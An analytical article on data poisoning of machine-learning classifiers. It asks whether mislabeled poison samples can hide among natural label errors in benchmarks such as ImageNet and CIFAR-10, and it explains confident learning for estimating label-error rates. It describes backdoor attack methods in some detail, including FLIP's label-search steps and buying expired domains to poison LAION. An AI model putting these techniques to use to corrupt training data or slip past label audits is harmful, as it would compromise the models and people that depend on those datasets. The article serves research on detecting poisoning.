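# Natural label errors in benchmark datasets and the detection of mislabeled poison samples

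## Mislabeled poison samples and the argument from natural errors

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered or mislabeled examples to a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Many of these attacks rely on plainly wrong labels, such as "deer" for a photo of a truck. Large datasets already contain accidental label errors, so a few deliberate ones might be mistaken for accidents. Security researchers nonetheless often assume that mislabeled poison samples are easy to catch, because anyone who looks at the photo can see the mistake.

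### How datasets get their labels

A labeled dataset is a collection of examples (photos, film reviews, sound clips), each with a label that names a class. A classifier is a model that predicts the class of a new example. It learns from the labeled examples by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that its predictions fit the labels better. Training does not check whether the labels are correct, so if a photo of a truck is labeled "deer", the classifier is pushed toward predicting "deer" for that photo.

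A benchmark is a public dataset that researchers use to compare models. They train a model on one part and hold back another, the test set, to measure accuracy, which is the share of test examples for which the model predicts the given label.

The best-known image benchmark is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the version for the 2012 competition, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Its makers took the class names from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and searched for them on several image search engines in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The search term became each image's proposed label before anyone had looked at the image. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the candidate images next to a definition of the class and marked the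 ones that contained the object. An image was included only if it received a convincing majority of votes. The number of votes needed depended on the class. For example, five people might have to vote on whether an image showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer on whether it showed a cat.

ImageNet's workers only confirmed or rejected a label. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), nobody suggested a similar class that might fit better. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that most researchers still use the 2012 labels despite repeated reports of errors.

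CIFAR-10 is much smaller. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes are everyday categories such as cat, dog, deer and truck. Here too, the first label was the search term used to find the image. Students paid by the hour removed images that did not match the term, and the dataset's makers then checked every label themselves, which would hardly be possible with a million images.

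Labels for text often come from something people did for another purpose. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes three examples. In 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups, the label is the group in which the post appeared. In the IMDB collection of film reviews, a score of 4 or less out of 10 makes a review negative and a score of 7 or more makes it positive. Amazon Reviews uses the customer's star rating. The people who wrote these texts also supplied the labels, and a review that praises the acting at length is labeled negative if its writer gave the film a 4. Other developers pay for labels. Companies such as Scale AI and Appen sell human labeling and data cleaning, according to *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025).

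A natural label error is a wrong label that an annotator or an automatic labeling process assigns without intent to harm. Each of the methods above allows some of these errors.

### Backdoors, triggers and three kinds of poison

A poison sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by an input pattern called the trigger. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs that contain the trigger.

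*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) illustrates a backdoor attack with trucks and deer. The trigger is a small patch in each corner of the image, and the target class is "deer". The backdoored classifier labels an ordinary truck correctly but labels the same truck "deer" when the patches are added. Because the classifier behaves normally on images without the patches, its accuracy on clean test images does not reveal the backdoor.

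The standard way to plant a backdoor, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, describe it, is simple. The attacker picks a few ordinary images at random, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target class and puts them into the training set. Nothing else about a truck suggests "deer", so the model learns to rely on the patches. To measure the result, Turner and colleagues use the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, leaving out inputs that belong there anyway:

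$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x$, and $y$ is the true class. The rate is rarely zero even without an attack, because any classifier makes some mistakes. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer.

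Poison samples differ in what the attacker has touched.

A dirty-label poison has a label that does not match its content, such as the truck with four patches and the label "deer". *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a person, such as a photo of a deer labeled "deer", with the patches added. This kind of attack is harder to make work, because the model can recognize the deer by its shape without learning the patches. When Turner and colleagues limited the standard attack to images of the target class, it failed. They then distorted each image slightly before adding the trigger, so that a model would find it hard to classify but a person would still see the right animal. They wanted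 the labels to look correct because they thought wrong ones would reveal an attack, a view they supported with a small filtering experiment. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a newer clean-label attack, relies on the same assumption.

A label-only poison is a dirty-label poison in which only the label is wrong. For example, an unaltered photo of a truck is labeled "deer". This suits an attacker who labels the data but does not supply it, such as a group of crowd workers or an outside labeling company. No training image contains the trigger, which raises the question of how the model learns it.

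One method uses a feature that some images already have. In the simplified example from *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker gives the target label to every photo taken on a cloudy day, and the model learns to associate clouds with that class. The actual attack uses a less visible feature, a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom-right corner. The attacker relabels the images with the highest sums. A slight change to the corner of any new image then raises its sum enough to trigger the backdoor.

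Jha and colleagues start from a trigger of the attacker's choice. Their attack, FLIP, has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on a conventionally poisoned copy of the dataset, patches included, and records how its parameters change during training. This "expert" model never leaves the attacker's hands.
2. The attacker searches for labels that would make training on the clean images change the parameters in nearly the same way. At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as mostly "truck" and partly "deer".
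3. The attacker turns the mixtures back into ordinary labels. Only the images for which a wrong class beats the right one by the widest margin get a new label.

The second step works by making the following quantity small:

$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}$$

Both training steps start from the expert's parameters $\theta_k$. One uses the poisoned images and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$; the other uses clean images with the new labels and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. If the two steps always produced the same parameters, the victim's model would become the expert, including its backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, and the attacker hopes it is close enough to implant the backdoor.

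Wrong labels can also do harm without a backdoor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who makes a spam filter worse by marking some spam as legitimate mail. The literature usually calls this label flipping. It also calls clean-label poison "label-consistent" and label-only poison "clean-image".

### Checking the labels

A label audit is a check of a dataset's labels, by people or software, before a model is trained on them. In the setting that Dey and Islam study, the defender doing the audit has only the images and their labels. The defender has no trusted sample to compare them with and does not know which classes are involved or whether an attack has taken place.

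An automated audit of the kind they examine needs a way to describe each image in numbers, a score for how suspicious its label is, and a rule for what to delete. One of their scores is the share of the 20 most similar images that have a different label. Suppose a truck is labeled "deer" and 18 of the 20 images most similar to it have some other label. Its score is 0.9, so a rule that deletes everything above 0.5 would remove it.

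Three figures measure how well an audit finds poisons. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 images, 10 of them poisons, and an audit might flag 40 images, 8 of them poisons.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of poisons flagged | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged samples that are poisons | 8 of 40, or 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-poisons flagged | 32 of 990, or about 3.2% |

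The same 32 images give a low false positive rate but also low precision, because poisons are so rare that even a small share of the other images outnumbers them.

The audit can have low precision on poisons and still be good at finding wrong labels. Suppose 20 of those 32 images are natural errors and 12 have correct labels. Then 28 of the 40 flagged images are mislabeled, which is a decent result for someone who wants a cleaner dataset. Someone looking for an attacker has 8 poisons mixed with 20 natural errors, and can't tell them apart from the three figures.

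### The argument

Jha and colleagues make a short version of the argument when they explain why they studied label-only attacks. Crowd workers vary in quality and their labels are noisy, they write, so a group of workers acting together could easily mislabel a dataset on purpose without anyone noticing. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Datasets contain many natural label errors.
2. An attack needs few mislabeled samples by comparison.
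3. Deliberate mislabels resemble natural ones.
4. Audits miss wrong labels or leave them in place.

If all four hold, dirty-label poisons can pass.

The first two premises concern the ratio of natural errors to poisoned labels. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images has 1,000 natural errors and an attacker adds 100 wrong labels. If both kinds are equally easy to find, a wrong label that a reviewer finds will be an honest mistake ten times out of eleven, so the reviewer has little reason to suspect an attack. With only 20 natural errors, most of the wrong labels would be the attacker's. Attackers also have reason to change few labels, because too many wrong ones make the data look suspicious and the model less accurate. The attack in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* therefore limits the share of labels it changes.

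The third premise can fail in two ways. A single poison may look odd, as when annotators mostly confuse cats with dogs and a truck is labeled "deer". The truck stands out however often cats and dogs are mixed up. Or each poison may look like an ordinary slip while the whole set does not, for example because a hundred unrelated mistakes all assign the label "deer". A person who checks images one at a time would notice only the first problem, but software that compares the whole dataset might detect the second.

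The argument depends on the fourth premise more than it seems to. An audit can stop an attack that nobody recognizes. A reviewer who changes "deer" back to "truck" removes the poisoned label even if they think somebody clicked the wrong button. A poison that looks like a natural error therefore avoids suspicion but can still be corrected. It survives only if reviewers miss the wrong label or the people in charge decide that fixing it is not worth the trouble. The second possibility is plausible because, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, many companies regard outsourced labeling as safe even with some errors, since small inaccuracies are thought to barely affect the finished model.

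If nobody checks the labels, mislabeled poisons get through even when the dataset has no natural errors. The argument from natural errors therefore holds only if those errors make it easier for poisons to get through, either because the poisons are harder to find among them or because people get used to tolerating wrong labels.

Natural label errors can only make a poison sample's wrong label look like an ordinary mistake. If a mislabeled photo of a truck also has a patch in each corner, a reviewer can notice the patches, which a labeling mistake wouldn't explain. The argument therefore fits best when the poison changes only the label.

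## The claim that mislabeled poisons are easy to catch

This claim rests on an experiment that Turner and colleagues describe in one paragraph of their paper. They ran it to explain why they wanted poisons with correct-looking labels.

### The loss-ranking experiment

Turner and colleagues imagined a defender who uses simple software to pick out odd samples and then looks at those samples by eye. For the software, they trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 clean images, which they say a defender could get from a trusted source or by checking images thoroughly. Then they planted 100 standard poisons, each with a trigger and a changed label, among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and scored every image with the classifier.

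The score was the classifier's loss, which measures how badly its prediction fits the given label. With the most common type of loss, the formula is

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{label})$$

where $p(\text{label})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label in the dataset. Suppose a photo of a truck has the label "deer" and the classifier thinks there is a 1% chance that it shows a deer. The loss is then about 4.6. If the classifier gives a label a probability of 70%, the loss is only about 0.36. Wrong labels therefore tend to have high losses, but so do correct labels on images that the classifier misreads.

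The poisons tended to have higher losses than the other images. About 20 of them were among the 300 images with the highest loss, and Turner and colleagues could see that several had the wrong label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the number as "over 20". The table compares the result with what a reviewer could expect from 300 images picked at random.

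| | 300 random images | 300 highest-loss images |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons found | 0.6 on average | About 20 |
| Recall | 0.6% | 20% |
| Precision | 0.2% | About 7% |
| Images inspected per poison | 500 | 15 |
| Poisons left in the dataset | More than 99 on average | About 80 |

The ranking turned up roughly 33 times as many poisons as random inspection would, a large gain from a classifier trained on so few images. Still, the reviewer would look at 14 other images for every poison found and never see four fifths of the poisons.

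Turner and colleagues do not report how many of the other 280 images had wrong labels. For a similar test with 75 poisons, they show the 20 images with the highest loss and note that most high-loss images were not poisons. The labels printed in the earlier version confirm this. Every poison was labeled "airplane", the target class, but 13 of the 20 images had other labels, such as "dog" or "ship", so those 13 were not poisons. Some may have been natural label errors, and others may have been correctly labeled images that the classifier got wrong.

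The difference matters for the argument from natural errors. If all 280 had correct labels, the only wrong labels a reviewer would find would be the 20 poisons. If 100 of the 280 were natural errors, 100 of the 120 wrong labels would be accidental.

### Three senses of "easy to catch"

Turner and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels make standard poisons easy to detect. This could mean at least three things:

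1. A person who looks at the sample sees that the label is wrong.
2. A filter ranks the sample near the top of its list of suspects.
3. The audit stops the attack.

The experiment reasonably supports the idea that a person can see the wrong label. The standard attack picks its images at random, so it produces many obvious mismatches, such as trucks labeled "deer". However, the people who looked at these samples had planted the poisons themselves and knew what to look for. Random selection also means that some poisons aren't mislabeled, because in a dataset with ten equally large classes, about one image in ten already belongs to the target class. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) later tested human reviewers, who were good at spotting poisons with changed labels but still missed many.

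The evidence that the poisons rank high is weaker. A fifth of them were in the top 0.6% of the list, which is far better than chance. Many of the others probably ranked fairly high too, because the classifier in the earlier version gave near-zero probability to the labels of most poisons. A defender with more time could have gone further down the list, but would have had to look at more harmless images.

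The ranking also depends on having clean images. A random sample of 1,024 images from the poisoned dataset would contain about two poisons, and Turner and colleagues did not test the ranking with such a sample. Some other defenses fail when their clean set contains poisons. Zeng and colleagues tried a detector that caught nearly all poisons when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3% when one of the 100 was a poison.

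Turner and colleagues did not remove the 20 poisons and retrain the model, so the experiment does not show whether the audit stops the attack. Another result in the same paper suggests that the backdoor would have survived. When they reproduced the standard attack, about 75 poisons were enough to make it very successful, and removing 20 out of 100 would have left 80.

The comparison isn't exact, because the remaining 80 are the poisons whose labels the classifier rated least implausible, not a random selection. A model learns the trigger best from images that are hard to classify, so these 80 may be weaker than average, though probably not by much, given how implausible most of the labels were.

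The audit could also stop the attack by alerting the defender. Twenty images with the same wrong label and the same black-and-white pattern in the corner would be hard to explain as accidents. A defender who noticed the pattern could search the rest of the dataset for it, or stop using the dataset. Turner and colleagues seem to have had this in mind, since they predict in the earlier version that the mislabeled samples would lead to further inspection. Label-only poisons would have no such pattern to search for.

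Dey and Islam tested label-only attacks and retrained the model after each audit. They found that the audit with the better detection score did not always produce the safer model, and that past a certain point, catching more poisons stopped reducing the attack's success.

### How the claim led to clean-label attacks

Turner and colleagues accept that an attacker might get past their simple filter, but they argue that a better filter could still flag the poisons and that a person would then probably look at them. So they tried to make the flagged samples look correctly labeled to whoever checked them, rather than trying to avoid being flagged. In the earlier version, one of their clean-label poisons appeared among the 20 most suspicious images, but its label looked correct.

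This reasoning holds as long as people can recognize a wrong label and someone looks at the flagged samples. The filter doesn't have to find most of the poisons, because finding a single one might give the attacker away. A 20% chance of discovery per poison is therefore a good reason for an attacker to worry, but it gives a defender much less reason to feel safe, because about 80% of the poisons would go undetected.

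In the earlier version, Turner and colleagues also write that standard datasets contain so many low-quality samples that a few more, such as their slightly distorted images, are unlikely to raise suspicion. The argument from natural errors applies the same reasoning to labels, which suggests that mislabeled poisons could also go unnoticed. Turner and colleagues do not apply it this way, and treat a clearly wrong label as suspicious however many others the dataset contains.

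Attackers already had another reason to want clean labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that their attacker needs no control over the labeling, which helps someone who can put a photo online but can't choose its label.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Mądry also co-wrote, gives both reasons: dirty-label attacks require access to the labeling process and are likely to be detected if a person inspects the samples by hand. This is a more careful claim than "easy to catch" because it doesn't assume that anyone will inspect them. Elsewhere, the survey mentions that changing only the labels has the advantage of leaving no strange-looking marks in the data for the victim to notice.

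### Repetition in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still make the claim, usually when they introduce clean-label attacks. Some are cautious. *Checkerboard* states that a mismatch between image and label "may raise suspicion during inspection", and cites only Turner and colleagues for this. Kirci and Gursoy extend the point to text with their hypothetical example of a mislabeled hate-speech tweet.

Other papers are more confident. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, consider attacks in which the trigger is a real object, such as a pair of sunglasses. They write that the wrong labels expose these attacks to human inspection, especially when the same object is visible in every poison. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) says that dirty-label attacks can be detected even when the trigger is hard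 to see. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, consider models that describe images in words. They call clean-label poisoning stealthier because checks for inconsistent labels are less likely to find it. All three papers make these claims as background, without a new test of how often people or software catch the wrong labels.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) make the claim most strongly in *SAGE*, where they write that inspection "would immediately expose a flipped label". They cite the trial by Zeng and colleagues only to show that reviewers missed over 86% of poisons with unchanged labels. They could have checked their claim against the same trial, which also included poisons with changed labels.

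Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write that dirty-label poisons are often the easiest kind to detect. They cite two detectors from 2018 as examples of methods that work. Both look for unusual patterns inside a model trained on the poisoned data, which is different from a person noticing a wrong label. But Abbasi and colleagues also write that in large, noisy or poorly curated datasets, many poisons may escape detection and the attack may still work. This is close to the argument from natural errors, although they give no figures for it.

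The claim matters less for datasets that nobody inspects. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) notes that researchers who attacked ordinary labeled datasets needed complicated arguments to explain how poisons would get into data that people had reviewed. Many newer models learn from noisy web data that gets far less review. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) says that attacks on such data do not need to fool human annotators.

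Size is one reason datasets go unreviewed. Turner and colleagues looked at 300 images, or 0.6% of CIFAR-10. The same share of ImageNet's training set would be more than 7,000 images. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images from the web, it would be about 2.4 million.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a way to create a mismatch without access to the labels. LAION-400M consists of captions and web addresses, and users download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains that anyone can buy. The new owner can put a different image at the old address, while the caption in the dataset stays the same. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000. Checking the captions when the dataset came out would not have caught this, because the original images were still there.

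## What counts as a label error, and how confident learning estimates the rate

The argument from natural errors depends on how many wrong labels datasets already contain. Counting them requires deciding which labels are wrong, which is often harder than it is for a truck labeled "deer".

### When a label is wrong

*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of a label error as a sample whose label does not represent its true class, such as a frog labeled "cat" in CIFAR-10. This definition assumes that every sample has exactly one true class and that someone can find out which. These assumptions hold for the frog but not for many other images.

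Some images have several valid labels. One ImageNet photo labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a cell phone and a desk, all separate classes. Volkov and colleagues call such a label correct but incomplete. They relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers usually test on, and found objects from more than one class in a third of them. Because the original label usually came from the search term used to find the image, it often didn't name the most prominent object. A single object can also belong to two classes, such as "cardigan" and "wool."

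Other images have no valid label. Volkov and colleagues report that about 3.8% of the validation images show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had earlier put the figure at about 5% in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, after relabeling 625 of the classes. A reviewer can delete these images but can't correct their labels.

Near-identical species cause a different problem, because an ordinary reviewer may not be able to tell from the picture that a label is wrong. Volkov and colleagues describe a photo labeled "Saharan horned viper" that actually showed a sidewinder, which most people could not tell from the viper. The annotators identified the snake through a reverse image search that led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Kisel and colleagues had left most wildlife classes out of their relabeling because they are so hard to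 annotate.

Annotators also disagree about ordinary images, especially small ones. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counts a CIFAR-10 label as wrong if the most common vote is for another class, which happens for 0.8% of the images. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead labeled each image with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, and 5.1% of those labels were wrong. One annotator's disagreement with a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is an error.

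Finally, the classes themselves may be unclear. Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun, and they revised class definitions during annotation. A dataset may also lack definitions. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "memo". Its makers admitted that the categories were not perfectly distinct but never published criteria for them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had to write their own criteria before they could call any label wrong.

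### Four categories and a narrower rule

In their 2021 study, Northcutt and colleagues used software to pick out suspicious items and suggest a different label for each. Five crowd workers then said whether they saw the given label, the suggested label, both or neither. If at least three chose only the given label, it counted as correct. The researchers counted the other suspicious items as errors and sorted them into four categories based on the workers' answers.

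| Category | What most workers saw | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable | The suggested label | A frog labeled "cat" |
| Multi-label | Both labels | A mantis and a fence, labeled "mantis" |
| Neither | Neither label | An image labeled "deer", with "bird" suggested |
| Non-agreement | No answer had a majority | An image labeled "automobile", with "airplane" suggested |

This definition is broad enough that the mantis counts as an error even though its label is right, and so does an image on which the workers merely disagree.

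Guo uses a narrower rule for ImageNet. A label is wrong only if the annotators marked neither its class nor a class that means the same thing, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop". Under this rule the mantis has a correct label. Guo excludes the 2% of images about which the annotators were unsure.

The narrower rule is better for comparing label errors with poisons. A dirty-label poison has a label that doesn't match its content, whereas "mantis" matches a photo of a mantis and a fence. Counting such photos as errors would exaggerate how many wrong labels a poison could be hidden among.

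Even with a clear rule, relabeling projects can disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo applied the rule to the new labels from Volkov and colleagues and, in a similar form, to ReaL, an earlier project in which raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images under one relabeling and 15.7% under the other. These figures imply that it is wrong under both for only about 6% of images, roughly a third of those where it is wrong under at least one.

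### How confident learning works

Relabeling a whole dataset by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often let software choose what people should check. The 2021 study used confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It estimates how many labels are wrong and lists the most suspicious ones. It needs only the given labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities, and works as follows:

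1. Split the data into parts, for example four. Train a model on all parts but one and use it to predict class probabilities for the part left out. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take all examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Find the likely true class of each example, which is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one. If none does, leave the example out. Then make a table that counts the examples for each pair of given label and likely class.
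4. Scale up each row of the table so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. Divide everything by the size of the dataset.
5. Add up the cells in which the given label and the likely class differ. The sum is the estimated share of wrong labels.
6. Calculate each example's margin, which is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other class. If the estimate is 5%, flag the 5% of examples with the lowest margins.

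In symbols, $\hat p_j(x)$ is the predicted probability that example $x$ belongs to class $j$, $X_j$ is the set of examples labeled $j$, and $n$ is the size of the dataset. $C_{ij}$ is the number of examples with the label $i$ and the likely class $j$. The threshold, the scaled table and the estimated error rate are then:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p_j(x)$$

$$\hat Q_{ij}=\frac{|X_i|}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

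$$\hat\rho=1-\sum_i \hat Q_{ii}$$

The first step guards against memorization, since a model trained for long enough learns to predict even the wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained models on versions of CIFAR-10 in which 8% to 58% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the data, the models' predictions differed from the given labels about as often as those labels were wrong. After 40 passes, they differed at most 1.9% of the time. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes held-out predictions as an optional design choice, and the result after two passes suggests that predictions from a model early in training might work instead.

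The separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Without them, if a model assigned too much probability to one class, too many examples would appear to belong to it. This can easily happen with unbalanced data such as Amazon Reviews, where 79% of the reviews in the 2019 experiments had five stars.

### An example with three classes

All numbers in this example are invented. A dataset has 1,000 images, of which 400 are labeled "cat", 400 "dog" and 200 "truck". The model finds cats and dogs hard to tell apart but is usually sure about trucks, so the thresholds are 0.50 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.90 for truck. Here are five of the images:

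| Given label | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(truck) | Likely class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | Cat | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 | Dog | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 | Cat | −0.13 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | None | 0.75 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | Dog | −0.86 |

The image with a 0.48 probability of being a cat counts as a likely dog, although "cat" is the model's top guess. A probability of 0.48 is a little low for a cat in this dataset, and 0.43 is fairly high for a dog. The image labeled "dog" reaches the thresholds for both animals and counts as a likely cat because that class is more probable. The truck with a probability of 0.85 reaches no threshold and isn't counted, although its label seems correct.

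Counting all 1,000 images in this way gives the following table:

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Likely truck | Images counted | Images with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 225 | 25 | 0 | 250 | 400 |
| Dog | 15 | 285 | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Truck | 0 | 4 | 156 | 160 | 200 |

The method counted 250 of the 400 images labeled "cat", so it multiplies that row by 1.6, which gives 360 likely cats and 40 likely dogs. The same scaling gives 20 likely cats among the images labeled "dog" and 5 likely dogs among those labeled "truck". The total is 65 wrong labels out of 1,000, or 6.5%, up from 44 before scaling. The method assumes that uncounted images have errors at the same rate as counted images with the same label.

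The method then flags the 65 images with the lowest margins. The supposed truck with a margin of −0.86 is almost certainly among them, but the image with a margin of 0.05 might not be, even though it contributed to the count.

The 2019 paper also describes other ways to choose the suspected errors. One is to flag the 44 mismatched images directly. Another is to go through the scaled table cell by cell, flagging the 40 "cat" images that look most like dogs, then the 20 "dog" images that look most like cats, and so on.

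### What it assumes and where it fails

Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise, which means that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class but not on the particular example:

$$p(\text{given label}\mid\text{true class},\,x)=p(\text{given label}\mid\text{true class})$$

Confident learning assumes that the probability of each wrong label depends only on an image's true class, not on the particular image. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang find this reasonable because a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". But the assumption also implies that a sharp photo of a leopard is mislabeled as often as a blurry one, and Jakubik and colleagues point out that people are more likely to mislabel poor-quality images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) tested the assumption on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 relabeled by crowd workers. The errors depended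 on the image in every class except "automobile", where the test found no significant effect.

The estimate could be too low if people mislabel mostly unclear images and those images tend to reach no threshold. The scaling step would then apply the error rate of the easier images to the unclear ones.

When the assumption holds, the method can in theory find every wrong label without flagging any correct ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove this for models whose probability errors stay within certain limits. For example, suppose a dog is labeled "fox", the ideal probability for "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8. The method can still find the error if the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, but not if it gives 0.7. The method wrongly flags a correct label when the model gives some other class a high enough probability.

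In practice the method misses some wrong labels and flags some correct ones. The 2019 paper tested it on CIFAR-10 after switching 20% of the labels at random, with some mix-ups more common than others. The method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of its flags were right. The test was fairly favorable because these artificial errors followed the class-conditional assumption. Li and colleagues got more accurate flags with a newer model. On average over 11 sets of noisy labels, 85% of the flags were right and the estimated error rate was 93% of the true one. Among labels they treated as clean, the method still flagged 0.3% for CIFAR-10 and 4.6% for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, though some of these may have been natural errors.

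False alarms often come from unusual examples of a class. In the 2021 study, these included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labeled as an airplane. Sarcasm also caused false alarms in Amazon Reviews, where the method suggested five stars for a one-star review that read, "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b."

Overlapping classes also look like label errors. The largest mismatch in ImageNet's training set was 645 images labeled "projectile" that the model classified as "missile". Another 539 were labeled "tub" but classified as "bathtub", and 417 involved two classes that are both called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. Many of these labels are defensible. When Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang checked 500 randomly chosen flagged images from the training set, 58% were either label errors, images with several valid labels,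 or cases of overlapping classes, and the other 42% were false alarms.

A further problem is that the model learns from wrong labels on other examples, even though it is not trained on the label of the example it is judging. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) note in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* that models trained in the standard way tend to fit such errors, which makes them worse at finding others. If most sidewinders in a dataset were labeled "horned viper", a model would probably learn to give them that label.

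Jakubik and colleagues also criticize the use of ordinary predicted probabilities, because a prediction can be uncertain even when the model gives it a high probability. When they replaced these probabilities with measures of uncertainty, obtained by running the model with parts of it randomly switched off, they found more of the errors they had planted.

The method may do well on planted errors and still miss the errors people would recognize. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10 with those people recognized and found that they did not match well, so the flags are best treated as suggestions for a person to check.

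### The crowd workers' check

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten datasets for label errors in their 2021 study. They concentrated on test sets because researchers usually assume that those labels are correct. They used the validation set for ImageNet because its test labels are not public, and they searched all the data in the three datasets that had no separate test set.

Each worker on Mechanical Turk saw the flagged item next to typical examples of the given class and the suggested class. The two labels appeared in random order, so workers could not tell which one was already in the dataset. They took about 5 seconds per image and earned $7.20 an hour. The check cost $1,623.29 in total. For QuickDraw, a huge collection of doodles, and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

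| Dataset | Flagged | Checked | Judged wrong | Share of checked flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 (photos) | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| QuickDraw | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93 | 93 | 82 | 88% |
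| IMDB | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average, 51% of the flags were confirmed as label errors, but the share varied so much across the ten datasets that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. On CIFAR-10, four out of five flags were false alarms.

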